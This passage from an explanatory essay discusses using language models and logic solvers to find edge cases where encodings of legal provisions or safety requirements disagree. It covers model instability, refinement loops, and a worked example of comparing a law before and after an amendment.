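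The model can also make mistakes when it writes the stories. It is instructed to leave out facts that a reader would assume. A story about an eight-year-old, for instance, need not mention that the child is unmarried. This makes the stories read naturally, but a lawyer may assume something different from the model and so judge a different case from the one the solver produced. Vernie and Grabmair did not separately test whether the stories match the edge cases. The study also had no human subjects, so their view that a legal expert can settle or at least locate a disagreement "at a glance" is still untested. A careful office would show the lawyer the list of facts next to the story.

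### One attempt from each model

Because each model encoded each provision only once, the study can't separate a model's settled reading from chance.

Other research suggests that chance affects a model's output. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports that leading models of the time sometimes named different winners when they received the same hard question twice, even with the randomness setting at zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model list the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice. The agreement score between the model's two runs was 78.3 per cent, compared with 88.1 per cent between two human experts.

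*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) uses this variation to test for ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 encoded each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, with a fixed list of variables and a setting that encourages variety. A solver found that all five encodings were equivalent for 52 requirements. The other 12 averaged about four different encodings each. Two of the requirements set limits for blood flow of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the encodings disagreed at exactly 200, which belongs to both ranges.

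The technique can produce false alarms, because a model's encodings may vary through error even when the text is clear. It can also miss an ambiguity if all five encodings use the same reading. For example, a model that almost always reads an unmarked list as "any one is enough" would produce five identical encodings of the retention rule.

Combining the two designs would answer the question that Vernie and Grabmair leave open. If each of the nine models encoded a provision five times, the 45 encodings would form 90 pairs from the same model and 900 from different models. If 45 per cent of the same-model pairs and 50 per cent of the different-model pairs disagreed, most of the disagreement would be due to chance. If the figures were 5 and 50 per cent, each model would be encoding the provision consistently but different models would often encode it differently, so an office's choice of model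 would in effect determine which reading of the law it adopted.

### Letting the models settle it

An edge case shows exactly where two readings differ, so the models that wrote the encodings can use it to revise their own work. Saha and colleagues built such a loop. A solver finds sequences of events on which the four encodings differ, a language model judges which sequences the driving law allows, and the encoders revise. The process settled on a final encoding for 107 of the 108 sections.

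One of these encodings could never be violated, so it was useless. For each of the other 106, human raters looked at a sequence of events that the encoding treated as a violation and decided whether it really broke the law. They accepted 89 of the 106, or 84 per cent. The raters were told to accept a violation only if they were sure, so some of the 17 rejected encodings may be right. But the 89 accepted encodings were each tested on only one sequence, which leaves a lot of room for error.

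Vernie and Grabmair are working on a similar loop, in which the stories serve as feedback to the models. This seems sensible for plain mistakes like Kimi's treatment of the burden of proof, but it could do harm when a provision is open to two readings. The models would converge on one of them, and an official would receive a single encoding with no sign that there had been a dispute. Such a loop should at least keep the edge cases it resolved and record which reading was rejected.

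### What a reviewer can do with an edge case

An edge case gives the reviewer a small question, such as whether the hospital may keep its expired file. The case doesn't show which encoding is right, but somebody can answer the question from legal materials. If the answer is clear, the reviewer corrects the faulty encoding and keeps the case as a permanent test. The other encoding may have been right for a wrong reason, as GLM-5.1's was for Maria, so one correct verdict is only weak evidence that the rest of its tree is correct.

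If lawyers could defend both answers, the best remedy is often to change the text. Hall and Eiers had a model reword the 12 unstable requirements, using the cases on which the encodings differed. Afterwards, all five encodings of each requirement were equivalent. But the model had to decide, for example, which range includes a flow of 200, and the encodings could agree on an answer the engineers didn't want. With a statute, only the legislature can add the missing "or". Until it does, an office can record both readings and ask whoever has authority over the rule to choose.

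The reviewer also needs to know whether and how often each edge case occurs, because the solver counts logical combinations, so a case that affects half of all patients counts the same as one that affects nobody. Hall and Eiers exclude impossible combinations by giving the solver background facts, for instance that a flow rate can't be negative. The remaining edge cases can be used as database searches. For example, the hospital can count the files that have a legal basis, an expired period and no request. A clerk can set aside three such files, but if there are 40,000, the hospital needs to know how the law applies to them before it runs the program.

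The method doesn't require language models as encoders. Vernie and Grabmair suggest using it on encodings written by people. This could provide the comparison of verdicts that was missing from the Australian copyright experiment, which compared wording. They also suggest using the method to compare a law before and after an amendment.

Suppose encoding A is the accepted reading of the retention rule, and parliament wants hospitals to be able to keep an expired file while the patient is still in treatment. Let *t* stand for "treatment continues". A drafter encodes the change like this:

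- Old law: `b AND NOT (p OR e)`
- Amended law: `b AND (t OR NOT (p OR e))`

The disagreement function is `b AND t AND (p OR e)`, which has two prime implicants.

| Edge case | Old law | Amended law | Did parliament want this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, treatment continues, period expired | delete | keep | yes |
| Legal basis, treatment continues, erasure requested | delete | keep | no |

The second row would let a hospital refuse every patient who asks for erasure during treatment, which nobody had proposed. If the drafter instead writes `b AND NOT ((p AND NOT t) OR e)`, the comparison returns only the edge case that parliament intended to change: a file with a legal basis, an expired period, continuing treatment and no erasure request.

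Comparing two versions of a law is easier than comparing two models' trees, because one encoder can use the same atoms for both versions, which removes the need to match them. The drafter could run the comparison before parliament votes. It would not reveal a misreading of the original semicolon, because both versions would contain the same `OR`.
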